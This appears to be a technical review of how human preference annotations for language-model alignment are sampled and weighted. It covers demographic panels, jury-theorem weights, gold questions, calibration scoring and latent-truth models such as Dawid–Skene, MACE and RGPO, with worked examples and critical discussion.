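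The panel is meant to represent Americans, but only 56 of its 145 members took part from the US. Another 27 came from the UK, so a retired British Protestant could fill a place meant for an American one. Using the panel this way assumes that people with the same seven traits have the same preferences in different countries. There is reason to doubt this, because Kirk and colleagues found in the PRISM data that model rankings varied with where participants lived.

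PRISM's responses also limit what reweighting its annotators can achieve. Zhang and colleagues relabelled PRISM's pairs as if every annotator preferred whichever response leaned more towards traditional values, which is as far as any set of annotator weights could push the labels in that direction. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these pairs with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The trained model beat the original on traditional values only 56% of the time, compared with 81% when they replaced PRISM's responses with ones generated to be diverse.

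The automated judge is another source of uncertainty. Its five rankings of the same answers agreed well with each other, but this doesn't show that the American public would agree with them. The models also started from checkpoints with no training in conversation, so a version that only learned to answer more fluently might score well on every clause. Because the constitution came out of a vote, a high score is also weak evidence that the model serves people whose preferred rules were voted down.

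*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, a later version of the work, adds other panel sizes, other weighting functions and a second dataset. Hard Panel remains the best on PRISM, but the benefit of sortition depends on the dataset, and Soft Panel does relatively better where picking one panel discards a lot of higher-quality data. The evidence so far supports a small gain from weighting the full pool, though the cause of that gain is uncertain. There is little reason so far to discard nine-tenths of the annotators.

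### Who picks the best model

Rankings offer a cleaner test because they don't require training a model. Kirk and colleagues asked what happens when one group picks a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew a group from PRISM's US or UK sample, found the model the group rated highest on average, and measured how much the whole sample and various subgroups liked that model.

Larger representative groups made better choices than smaller ones. In the US, a representative group of 100 people generally chose better for the population than 100 men did. But 100 white people appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than the representative group, while leaving non-white participants worse off. This is plausibly because white participants were most of the population, so their preferences dominated the average, and sampling only them gave a less noisy estimate of those preferences. A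 developer who validates an annotator pool by average satisfaction could therefore conclude that leaving out minorities had improved it.

No group would have chosen a model that pleased most people. The best-liked model in the US sample received the top rating in only 45% of the opening turns in which it appeared, even though it faced at most three rivals.

### HUMAINE's ranking by demographic group

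Petrova and colleagues built a much larger ranking, HUMAINE, in which 23,404 participants in the US and UK compared 28 models. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants and so stands to gain if developers want demographically stratified samples. Participants chose their own topic and wrote to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns, they picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four qualities. The 22 demographic strata covered age, ethnicity and political affiliation in each country, and one person could belong to several.

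The researchers fitted a hierarchical version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. Each model has a baseline skill *θ*, plus an adjustment *u* for each age group, ethnic group and political group. When models *i* and *j* meet, *i*'s advantage is

η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (1/√3)(Uᵢ − Uⱼ)

where *U* is the sum of a model's three adjustments for the participant in question. The probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss are proportional to e^η, ν and e^(−η), with *ν* setting how common ties are. If evenly matched models tie 10% of the time, an advantage of 0.2 gives *i* a 54% chance of winning, a 10% chance of a tie and a 36% chance of losing.

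Much as in MRP, the fitting procedure shrinks weakly supported adjustments towards zero, and each population-level skill is the baseline plus the census-weighted average adjustment on each axis.

Within an axis, the adjustments average zero when every group counts equally, so census weights change a model's skill only to the extent that the groups differ in size. Suppose a model gains 0.3 among people under 35, who make up 30% of adults, and loses 0.15 in each of two older groups, which make up 32% and 38%. Weighting lowers its skill by only 0.015. If the model instead gained 0.3 among White participants, representing 60% of adults, and lost 0.1 in each of three smaller ethnic groups, weighting would raise its skill by 0.14. Strong disagreement between groups of similar size can therefore leave the overall ranking almost unchanged.

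Rankings differed most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best.

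Some of these shifts must be noise. Each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model. Many models in the lower part of the table were also too close to separate, so a tiny change in score could move one several places. The gap between age and the other two axes is large enough to take seriously, unlike the gap between ethnicity and politics. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an account of an earlier release with 27 models, describes disagreement between ethnic groups as moderate and between political groups as low, the reverse of the order in the later figures. It also says that demographic differences were not large enough to fundamentally alter the top of the ranking.

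Age may also be a proxy for topic, since participants chose what to talk about. In PRISM, older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people, and some models did well on controversial topics but poorly on everyday ones. Weighting by age would correct for this only if participants raised the same topics as people their age in the population.

The model also adds the three adjustments together, which assumes, for example, that political affiliation has the same effect in every ethnic group. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption using the share of ties. Among Americans, combinations of age and politics accounted for 7% of the variation between cells beyond what the separate traits predicted. For politics and ethnicity in the UK, the figure was 50%. Some of those cells were tiny, with 26 observations for Black supporters of Reform UK, so part of that variation is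 chance.

Correct population weights can make an estimate worse if the largest groups are measured badly. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to generate opinions for demographic groups, then combined them to predict how a whole population would answer. Weighting every group equally worked better overall than weighting by population, partly because the errors were larger for groups with larger population weights. No human annotators took part, so the result isn't direct evidence about annotation pools, but the same problem could arise wherever a developer has good data on small groups and poor data on large ones.

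### Recruiting a balanced pool in five countries

All these corrections depend on who is in the annotator pool. Community Alignment, a preference dataset that Zhang and colleagues at Meta released, shows how hard that is to control even with a large budget. They hired 3,603 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling company, which paid between $28 and $90 an hour. The annotators made 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English.

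The instructions told annotators to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company or anyone else might value. This suits a dataset meant to record a population's views, whereas a shared rubric would have trained annotators to agree. The researchers still screened for effort. In some training tasks, only one response was relevant to the prompt, and they excluded annotators who missed it two or more times. Auditors also graded annotators' written reasons for their choices. The project removed more than 350 people in total for failing several quality or performance checks.

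The researchers aimed to match the age, gender and education of each country's generative AI users, and used national figures for ethnicity. The first wave of recruits was far from this target, so they ran a second wave aimed at under-represented groups. Even after that, 69% of the Indian annotators were men. People over 55 struggled with the annotation software and often needed help by video call. Everyone had to read instructions and write explanations in English, which probably kept out less educated people in the other four countries.

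For each country, the researchers then used the sortition algorithm from Flanigan and colleagues to pick a subset balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Together, these subsets include 2,215 people, or 61% of the total. Every group came within five percentage points of its target except people over 55 in France and Italy, who came within ten.

Education was too difficult to balance. In both the full US sample and the balanced subset, 77% of annotators had at least a post-secondary qualification. Annotators were not matched on politics, and balancing made the US sample slightly more lopsided politically. The share who leaned right fell from 17% to 15%, while the share who leaned left rose from 33% to 34%. Zhang and colleagues therefore call these subsets "balanced" and warn against treating them as fully representative.

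## Weighting annotators by measured accuracy and calibration

Quality checks like those of Zhang and colleagues either keep an annotator or remove them. Competence weighting instead varies how much each annotator counts. The mathematical case for it starts from a theorem about majority votes that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a group votes between two answers, one of which is correct. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, that *p* is above one half, and that voters make errors independently. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If *p* is 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11 and 98% in a group of 101.

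Secret voting is not enough to make errors independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, people who never meet can still err together because they share the same evidence. Annotators all read the same two responses, and a fluent response with a false claim may mislead most of them. If that happens on 10% of items, even a very large pool will get about 10% of items wrong.

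The theorem also assumes that one answer is correct regardless of how the vote goes. Some preference pairs have a correct answer, such as when one response contains code that runs and the other contains code that doesn't. But there may be no correct answer to which of two condolence letters has the better tone.

### Log-odds weights

Condorcet's voters were equally accurate. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best rule for unequal voters in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). It follows from Bayes' rule:

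1. Suppose answers X and Y are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, and annotator *i* is right with probability *pᵢ* whichever it is.
2. A vote for X from annotator *i* is *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*) times as probable if X is correct as if Y is. It therefore multiplies the odds on X by that ratio, and a vote for Y divides them by it.
3. Because errors are independent, the ratios for all the annotators can simply be multiplied together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each vote for X adds *wᵢ* and each vote for Y subtracts it, where

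wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

4. X is more likely to be correct whenever the sum is positive. Choosing the likelier answer for every possible pattern of votes gives the fewest errors, so no other rule can do better.

If X is more often correct than Y to begin with, the log of its prior odds goes into the sum as well.

If three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, a simple majority is right 79.2% of the time. This is the sum of the cases where all three are right (32.4%), where the first and exactly one other are right (43.2%), and where only the first is wrong (3.6%). The optimal weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker annotators have a combined weight of 0.81, so the first always decides and the group is right 90% of the time. When both of the others disagree with her, the odds are still 4 to 1 that she is right. At least six annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 would have to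 agree with each other to outvote her.

Weights matter most in small groups like this. A simple majority vote among about 40 annotators who are each right 60% of the time can match the first annotator's 90% accuracy, but most projects can't afford 40 judgements per item.

The formula gives a weight of zero to anyone who is right half the time and a negative weight to anyone who is right less often. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) notes that a negative weight reverses a person's vote, which is mathematically optimal but can cause problems in practice. Reversal makes sense when there is a correct answer. Suppose some annotators are right 60% of the time and the rest are always wrong. Under a condition that Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) derive in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, a simple majority of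 a large pool is then reliable only if more than five in six annotators are in the first group. The optimal rule has no such limit, because someone who is always wrong provides as much information as someone who is always right. On a preference pair, however, an annotator who keeps choosing against the supposed right answer may want something different, and a negative weight would count her choice as support for the response she rejected.

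Nitzan and Paroush derived their rule by assuming that people have "identical objectives" and differ only in their ability to find the best way of achieving them. On a divisive item, annotators have different objectives, so the derivation fails at its first step because there is no single *pᵢ* to estimate.

The weights are also optimal only for choosing an answer. A developer who used them to weight the loss of a reward model would get the wrong strength of preference. When the first annotator picks X and the other two pick Y, she has 73% of the total weight, so a model that fits the weighted votes exactly gives X a probability of 73%, while the correct probability by Bayes' rule is 80%.

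### Measuring accuracy with gold questions

The formula assumes that the developer knows each annotator's accuracy. The developer can estimate it directly with gold questions, whose answers are fixed in advance. The developer can put these questions in a qualifying test or hide them among ordinary items. The website test reCAPTCHA used a minimal version of the second approach, giving each person one item with a known answer and one without. Hidden questions probably measure everyday accuracy better, since people take more care when they know they are being tested.

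Qualifying tests are often short. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of how safely AI systems tutor students, asked undergraduates to sort ten science questions into sound and flawed ones, and accepted those who got at least eight right. At that pass mark, someone with a true accuracy of 70% still passes 38% of the time, and someone with 90% fails 7% of the time. Such a test catches people who are guessing, but it is too coarse for setting weights.

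The log-odds formula makes this problem worse because small differences in accuracy near 100% produce large differences in weight. The table shows the weight an annotator would get after ten gold questions under three rules that Berend and Kontorovich (2013) compare in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*.

| Correct out of 10 | Log-odds of the observed accuracy | Log-odds after adding one right and one wrong answer | Observed accuracy minus one half |
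|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 1.39 | 1.10 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 2.20 | 1.61 | 0.4 |
| 10 | infinite | 2.40 | 0.5 |

Under the first rule, an annotator with a perfect score can overrule everyone without one, and someone whose true accuracy is 90% gets a perfect score about a third of the time. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each annotator's test results solves this. It is also the optimal rule if every accuracy from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the test. A developer who expects most annotators to be fairly good can add more imaginary right answers than wrong ones.

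Berend and Kontorovich simulated groups of five voters to see how many test questions the rules need. With accuracies chosen to make the first and third rules differ as much as possible, the plain log-odds rule overtook the others at about 13 questions per person. With accuracies drawn at random between 0 and 1, it needed about 60 to overtake even the crude third rule, and the second rule was the best of the three throughout. Real annotators are seldom worse than chance, so neither figure applies to them directly. A better guide to precision is the estimated weight's standard error, which is approximately 1/√(*mp*(1 − *p*)) after *m* questions for an annotator with accuracy *p*. If that accuracy is 90%, the 95% range for it after 100 gold questions is still roughly 82% to 95%.

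Gold questions also take time that annotators could spend on items with unknown answers. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, calculated the best split between the two for numerical estimates such as prices. In their simplest model, each person's guesses are too high or too low by a constant amount, and measuring that bias with *k* gold questions makes the final error 1 + 1/*k* times what it would be if the bias were known. The benefit of adding gold questions therefore shrinks quickly after the first few. The best number is close to the square root of the number of items each person answers, or 9 out of 100. It rises to about 15 if people also differ in how erratic they are. Simulations and two real datasets, on the prices of household goods and the results of American football games, closely matched the theory. Yes-or-no answers carry less information than prices,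 so preference tasks would probably need more gold questions. Methods that also infer competence from the other items need fewer.

Weighting annotators by a single accuracy figure also assumes that their skill on the gold questions carries over to the rest of the work. An annotator who is excellent at spotting arithmetic errors may be poor at judging medical advice. Singer and colleagues allow an annotator's accuracy to depend on the item, which is more realistic but requires separate gold questions for each kind of item.

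### Whose answers are gold

Preference data often has no correct labels to test annotators against (*Users as Annotators*, 2025). Developers have dealt with this in two main ways.

One option is to test only on items where almost nobody could reasonably disagree, such as the training tasks in which Zhang and colleagues included only one relevant response. This measures attention. In the invented pool, gold questions drawn from the items on which the groups agree would give every annotator an expected accuracy of 90% and the same weight. Careless annotators would receive less weight, whichever group they belonged to. But nearly everyone who is trying passes such tests, so they provide little information about who judges well when the choice is hard.

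The other is to use the designers' own opinions as the gold answers. When Meta recruited annotators for *Llama 2* (2023), its open-weight language model, one test had 31 questions on grading and ranking responses, and candidates had to agree with the team's preferences on more than 26 to pass. Another required 80% agreement with the team's criteria. Coyne argues that testing people this way treats them as extensions of the designers, which also means the designers can overrule any judgement they think is wrong.

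The jury theorem still applies in this case, but "correct" means "what the designers would have said", so a bigger or better-weighted pool predicts the designers' opinions more reliably. That is a sensible goal if the developer wants to apply a written content policy consistently to hundreds of thousands of responses. It does not justify claiming that the result reflects what users want. Annotators from a group such as B also lose weight if the designers share A's views.

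### Calibration and scoring rules

Accuracy is an average over many items, but people usually know that some of their answers are less reliable than others. An annotator is well calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often she is right, so that she is right on 80% of the items where she says she is 80% sure. A well-calibrated annotator can still be less accurate than an overconfident one. Someone who is right 60% of the time and always says she is 60% sure is perfectly calibrated, but she is less accurate than someone who is right 90% of the time and always says she is 100% sure.

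If annotators report calibrated confidence, a developer can weight each vote separately. Suppose an annotator is 95% sure of one answer and 55% sure of another. If she is well calibrated, the log-odds formula gives her votes weights of 2.94 and 0.20. A developer who knew only her average accuracy of 75% would give both votes a weight of 1.10, which is too little for the first and too much for the second.

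The developer still has to check the stated confidence against results, since people judge their own reliability poorly. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which estimates of reliability based on people's answers were much better than their self-ratings.

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if people get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose an annotator believes there is a 70% chance that a response is factually correct:

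- If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.
- If she exaggerates and reports 100%, it is 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30.
- If she hedges and reports 50%, it is 0.25.

Without the squaring, the rule would no longer be proper, because it would reward exaggerated confidence. An annotator with a 70% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%. The loss used to train reward models is another proper scoring rule.

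Proper scoring rules reward knowledge as well as calibration. An annotator who answers "50%" to every question is well calibrated if the correct answer is yes half the time, but her Brier score of 0.25 is worse than an informed annotator's.

A scoring rule needs an outcome to score each answer against. *How many crowdsourced workers should a requester hire?* used a proper scoring rule to pay workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for two prediction tasks, where answers could be checked against actual events. Preference tasks usually lack that check, even when they collect probabilities. For *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), annotators read stories from several automatic writing systems and gave the probability that they would prefer one system's work to another's. An annotator who says 70% is describing her own taste. The natural test would be whether she later picks that system's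 stories about 70% of the time, but passing it would only show that she knows her own taste, which is no reason to give that taste more weight than anyone else's.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method for weighting people by calibration comes from risk analysis, where experts estimate quantities that nobody can yet measure, such as the failure rate of a new reactor part. The mathematician Roger Cooke described it in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) and called it the classical model. Experts answer the real questions along with a set of calibration questions, usually ten or more, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, with a 5% chance of missing on either side.

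The analyst scores each expert in two ways. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly. With 20 questions, the true value should fall below the expert's range once, above it once, and inside it nine times on each side of the median. An expert who gets exactly that pattern scores 1. If the true value falls outside the range four times on each side, and inside it six times on each side of the median, the score is about 0.006. The same proportions over ten questions would give 0.10, because a shorter test is weaker evidence of overconfidence.

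The informativeness score is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow. Each expert's weight is the product of their calibration and informativeness scores, or zero if their calibration is below a cutoff. The analyst can choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score. Calibration scores can vary by a factor of hundreds, while informativeness scores usually vary much less, so narrow ranges rarely make up for poor calibration. The final forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

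The main question is whether these weights beat equal weights on questions not used to set them. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), the decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recomputed the weights from the rest, and used them to forecast the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Cooke objected that this test is biased against his method, since removing a question raises the weights of the experts who did worst on it.

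Abigail Colson and Cooke later analysed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 32 studies when the same questions were used to set the weights and test the result. They did so in 26 studies when 80% of the questions were used to set the weights and the other 20% to test them, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand.

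That is good evidence that performance weighting does better on the measure Colson and Cooke used, which multiplies calibration by informativeness. On the held-out questions, though, the performance-weighted forecasts were only about 75% as well calibrated as the equally weighted ones by Cooke's score. They scored higher overall because they were about twice as informative. An analyst who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence could reasonably choose equal weights.

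To use the classical model, a developer would need numerical questions with known answers, and a range from every annotator for each one. A preference dataset typically records only which response each person chose. Annotators could instead estimate what share of adults would prefer the first response, and a representative survey could supply the true figure for some of the pairs. Coyne distinguishes people who are good at detecting a community's beliefs from people who represent those beliefs by belonging to a representative pool. A high score on these questions would identify people of the first kind, and would justify giving more weight to their estimates of public opinion, but not to their own preferences.

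## Inferring competence from agreement and consistency

Developers can also estimate competence from how often annotators agree, without using gold questions. If annotators make errors independently, those who are usually right will usually agree with each other.

Take again the three annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, choosing between two answers. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first agrees with each of the others on 58% of items (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). The other two agree with each other on 52%. A developer who has only these three rates can work back to the accuracies. Let *aᵢ* = 2*pᵢ* − 1, which is 0 for someone guessing and 1 for someone who is always right, and let *cᵢⱼ* be twice the agreement rate of annotators *i* and *j*, minus 1. Independence makes *cᵢⱼ* equal to *aᵢaⱼ*, so

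a₁ = √(c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃) = √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8

which is an accuracy of 90%.

The negative root, with accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40%, fits the same agreement rates equally well. Only the assumption that annotators are mostly better than chance rules it out. The calculation also fails if errors are not independent. Two annotators who share a misconception, or a taste that the third lacks, agree more often, and the formula counts the extra agreement as accuracy.

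### Average pairwise agreement

The simplest score is an annotator's average agreement with everyone else. In the example, it is 58% for the best annotator and 55% for each of the other two. The score ranks them correctly but understates the difference, since each of the weaker two makes four times as many errors as the best. The gap is small because an accurate annotator will often disagree with people who are often wrong.

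Researchers often correct agreement for chance. If two annotators agree on a share *A* of items and would agree on a share *C* by chance, the corrected score is (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*). Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that this correction can make accurate annotators look poor when one answer dominates. Suppose 95% of responses are harmless and two annotators are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 82% of responses. But each calls 86% of responses harmless, so they would agree on 76% by chance, and their corrected score is only 0.25.

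### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

The standard method for more annotators and more answers comes from medicine, where several doctors may record different histories for the same patient. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, describe each annotator by a confusion matrix. This table has a row for each true answer and a column for each answer the annotator might give, and each entry is the probability of that answer given that truth. The algorithm estimates the matrices and the true answers together:

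1. Guess the labels. Each answer's starting probability is its share of the votes, so if two of three annotators call a response harmful, it starts at 67% harmful.
2. Estimate the confusion matrices, treating the probabilities as fractions of an item. Suppose an annotator says "harmful" for two responses with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and "harmless" for two with 0.3 and 0.1. She has caught 1.5 of an expected 1.9 harmful responses, or 79%. The average probability over all items gives an estimate of how common each answer is.
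3. Update the labels with Bayes' rule, using the new matrices.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter give an example of step 3 in which the majority loses. Category 1 is the true answer for 20% of items. Two annotators choose it, and their votes are 1.9 and 2.2 times as likely if category 1 is correct as if category 2 is. A third annotator chooses category 2, and her vote is eight times as likely if category 2 is correct. The probability that category 1 is correct is then 11%. Even if both categories were equally common, it would be 34%.

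A full confusion matrix is more informative than a single accuracy figure because it separates bias from ignorance. Suppose an annotator labels 99% of harmful responses "harmful", but also 60% of harmless ones. Her accuracy may be low, but her "harmless" label multiplies the odds that a response is harmless by 40. An annotator who says "harmful" 90% of the time regardless of the truth has no effect on the aggregated labels.

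Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable as before, and Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". It can still settle on a local optimum, so the result depends on the starting guess. Starting from vote shares favours solutions in which the majority is usually right.

Besides independent errors, the model assumes that annotators behave the same way throughout, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. Fatigue breaks this assumption.

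Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to crowdsourced judgements of which dictionary sense a word had in a sentence, with up to 25 annotators per sentence. For most sentences it gave one sense a high probability, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the data cost less than half as much as with the conventional approach. But the model assumes that the word has one correct sense in each sentence, so these high probabilities are not evidence that it does.

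### MACE and CrowdTruth

Estimating a confusion matrix takes a lot of data per annotator when there are many possible answers. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, use a simpler model. On each item, annotator *j* gives the true label with probability *θⱼ*. Otherwise she "spams", drawing a label from her own fixed distribution regardless of the true label.

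Suppose *θⱼ* is 0.6 and the annotator always picks the first response when she spams. If she picks the second response, she must be giving the true label, so the second response is correct. If she picks the first, her vote is only 2.5 times as likely if the first response is correct as if the second is. The model therefore learns to discount habits such as always clicking the first response. But it assumes that anyone who tries gets the right answer, so it treats honest mistakes on hard items as spam.

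Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks with expert answers. The better version's estimates of *θⱼ* correlated at 0.90 to 0.91 with annotators' true accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for raw agreement. Label accuracy improved much less, because a majority of mostly competent people is already right on most items. MACE raised accuracy over a simple majority vote from 90% to 93% on one task and from 93% to 94% on another, and both methods scored 99% on the third.

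MACE also keeps every annotator. Hovy and colleagues note that dropping the annotators who agree least has no natural stopping point, because each removal raises average agreement until one person is left.

CrowdTruth is based on the view that disagreement often comes from an ambiguous item. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) calculates quality scores for annotators, items and answer options, each weighted by the others. All scores start at 1, and the algorithm recalculates them until they stabilize. An annotator's score is her average agreement with other individuals multiplied by the average similarity between her answers and the combined answers of everyone else. Both averages give less weight to items on which people disagree.

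In an example from *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021), 19 of 20 annotators choose A and one chooses B. In the first round, the dissenter scores zero on both measures for that item. The item's quality, which is the share of annotator pairs who agree, is 0.90, compared with 0.47 for an even split. An evenly split item therefore affects annotators' scores about half as much as a nearly unanimous one. This reduces the penalty for disagreeing on ambiguous items but does not protect a lone dissenter. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that filters that remove low scorers can distort the label distribution.

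### Annotator-specific Bradley–Terry models

All these methods need several annotators to judge the same item, but in most preference datasets each pair has only one judgement. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem when the same few items, such as competing AI models, appear in many comparisons. Its scores combine comparisons made by different people, so a developer can compare each annotator's judgements with them.

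One approach gives each annotator *u* a sharpness parameter *γᵤ*:

P(annotator u prefers i to j) = σ(γᵤ(sᵢ − sⱼ))

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares several models of this type, which estimate the item scores *s* and the parameters together. When two items' scores differ by 1, an annotator with *γ* = 2 picks the better item 88% of the time, and one with *γ* = 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. The second annotator's votes are close to random, so they have little influence on the scores.

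Crowd-BT, an earlier model by Chen and colleagues, assumes instead that annotator *u* reports the Bradley–Terry choice with probability *q* and the opposite choice otherwise. According to *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), Chen and colleagues stabilise the model's estimates when comparisons are scarce by adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, as judged by an imaginary perfect annotator.

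Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, model an unreliable annotator as sometimes flipping a coin rather than sometimes reversing her choice. For annotators who are better than chance, the two models are equivalent, since someone who reverses 20% of her choices behaves exactly like someone who flips a coin on 40% of them. The sharpness model differs from both because it predicts that a poor annotator will rarely get an obvious comparison wrong, which fits someone who cannot tell similar responses apart. The coin-flip model fits someone who isn't reading the responses, since it predicts errors at all levels of difficulty.

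Aczel and colleagues' algorithm weights each vote by the probability that it was informed. If an annotator makes an informed choice 60% of the time and picks an item that the current scores give a 90% chance of winning, her vote has a weight of 0.73. If she picks the other item, it has a weight of 0.23. The algorithm therefore gives less weight to surprising votes, even from annotators with high estimated competence. Aczel and colleagues report that it produced more robust rankings than the ordinary model on data that included the HUMAINE comparisons. Two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of ranking.

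### Reversing an annotator's choices

A negative sharpness parameter, or a Crowd-BT probability below one half, reverses an annotator's votes. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) used simulated annotators with known preferences to study when this reversal works. The votes alone do not determine whose votes should be reversed, because changing the sign of every score and every sharpness parameter leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

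The method resolves this by starting with all scores at zero and all annotators equally trusted, so the first training step is in effect a majority vote. It found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one with reversed preferences. With one reliable annotator and three reversed ones, it never did, and instead learned to trust the three and reverse the one. In a broader test with ten annotators, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, and about half the time when the numbers were equal.

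Such a model treats an annotator as reliable when she sides with the majority. It reverses her votes only if she opposes the consensus on most comparisons. Simulated annotators who reversed a quarter or half of their choices got parameters near zero or slightly above it. A person who disagrees with the rest of the pool only on some topics is therefore more likely to lose influence than to have her votes reversed, but she loses influence on every topic.

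### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the Dawid–Skene model to language-model training with Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). They assume that each comparison has a latent true preference, which can be response A, response B or a tie. They say this preference is a statistical device and is not meant to force one objectively correct answer, but in their equations, every departure from it counts as an annotator's error.

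RGPO first runs the algorithm on all the votes, with a three-by-three confusion matrix for each annotator. The annotator's reliability score is the average of the matrix's diagonal, which is her average chance of reporting the true preference. Someone whose answers are unrelated to the truth scores 0.33. RGPO then gives each pair its most probable label and deletes the pairs it labels as ties.

The remaining pairs get a training weight based on consensus. Leaving out votes for a tie, let *P* be the share of reliability-weighted votes for response A. The weight is

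s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P), then s̃ = ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1)

where *s* is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split, and *λ* controls how quickly the weight rises with consensus. With *λ* = 1 and equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote 0.64 and a 3–2 vote 0.51. No pair can fall below 0.5, whatever the value of *λ*, so the deletions are a much harsher treatment of disagreement than the weights.

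RGPO also deletes many pairs as ties. When Huang and colleagues weighted votes equally, 12% of pairs were ties in each of their two datasets. RGPO raised this to 29% in MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and to 32% in a collection of 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. It therefore trained on about a fifth fewer pairs than the baseline, which also excluded its ties. Huang and colleagues describe the deleted pairs as ambiguous and noisy, but a tie can mean either that annotators find the two responses equally good or that they are divided into two committed camps.

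They added RGPO to the training method DPO and its variants SimPO and IPO. The table gives win rates, in percent, without and with RGPO. AlpacaEval 2 (here corrected for response length) and Arena-Hard use a language model to compare a model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4.

| Data and method | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
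|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
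| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

RGPO improved 32 of 36 scores, including AlpacaEval's uncorrected win rates. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO. The largest came where ordinary SimPO training had sharply lowered performance. On HelpSteer2, that training cut Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%, and RGPO recovered only part of the loss. With DPO and IPO, the typical gain was one to three points.

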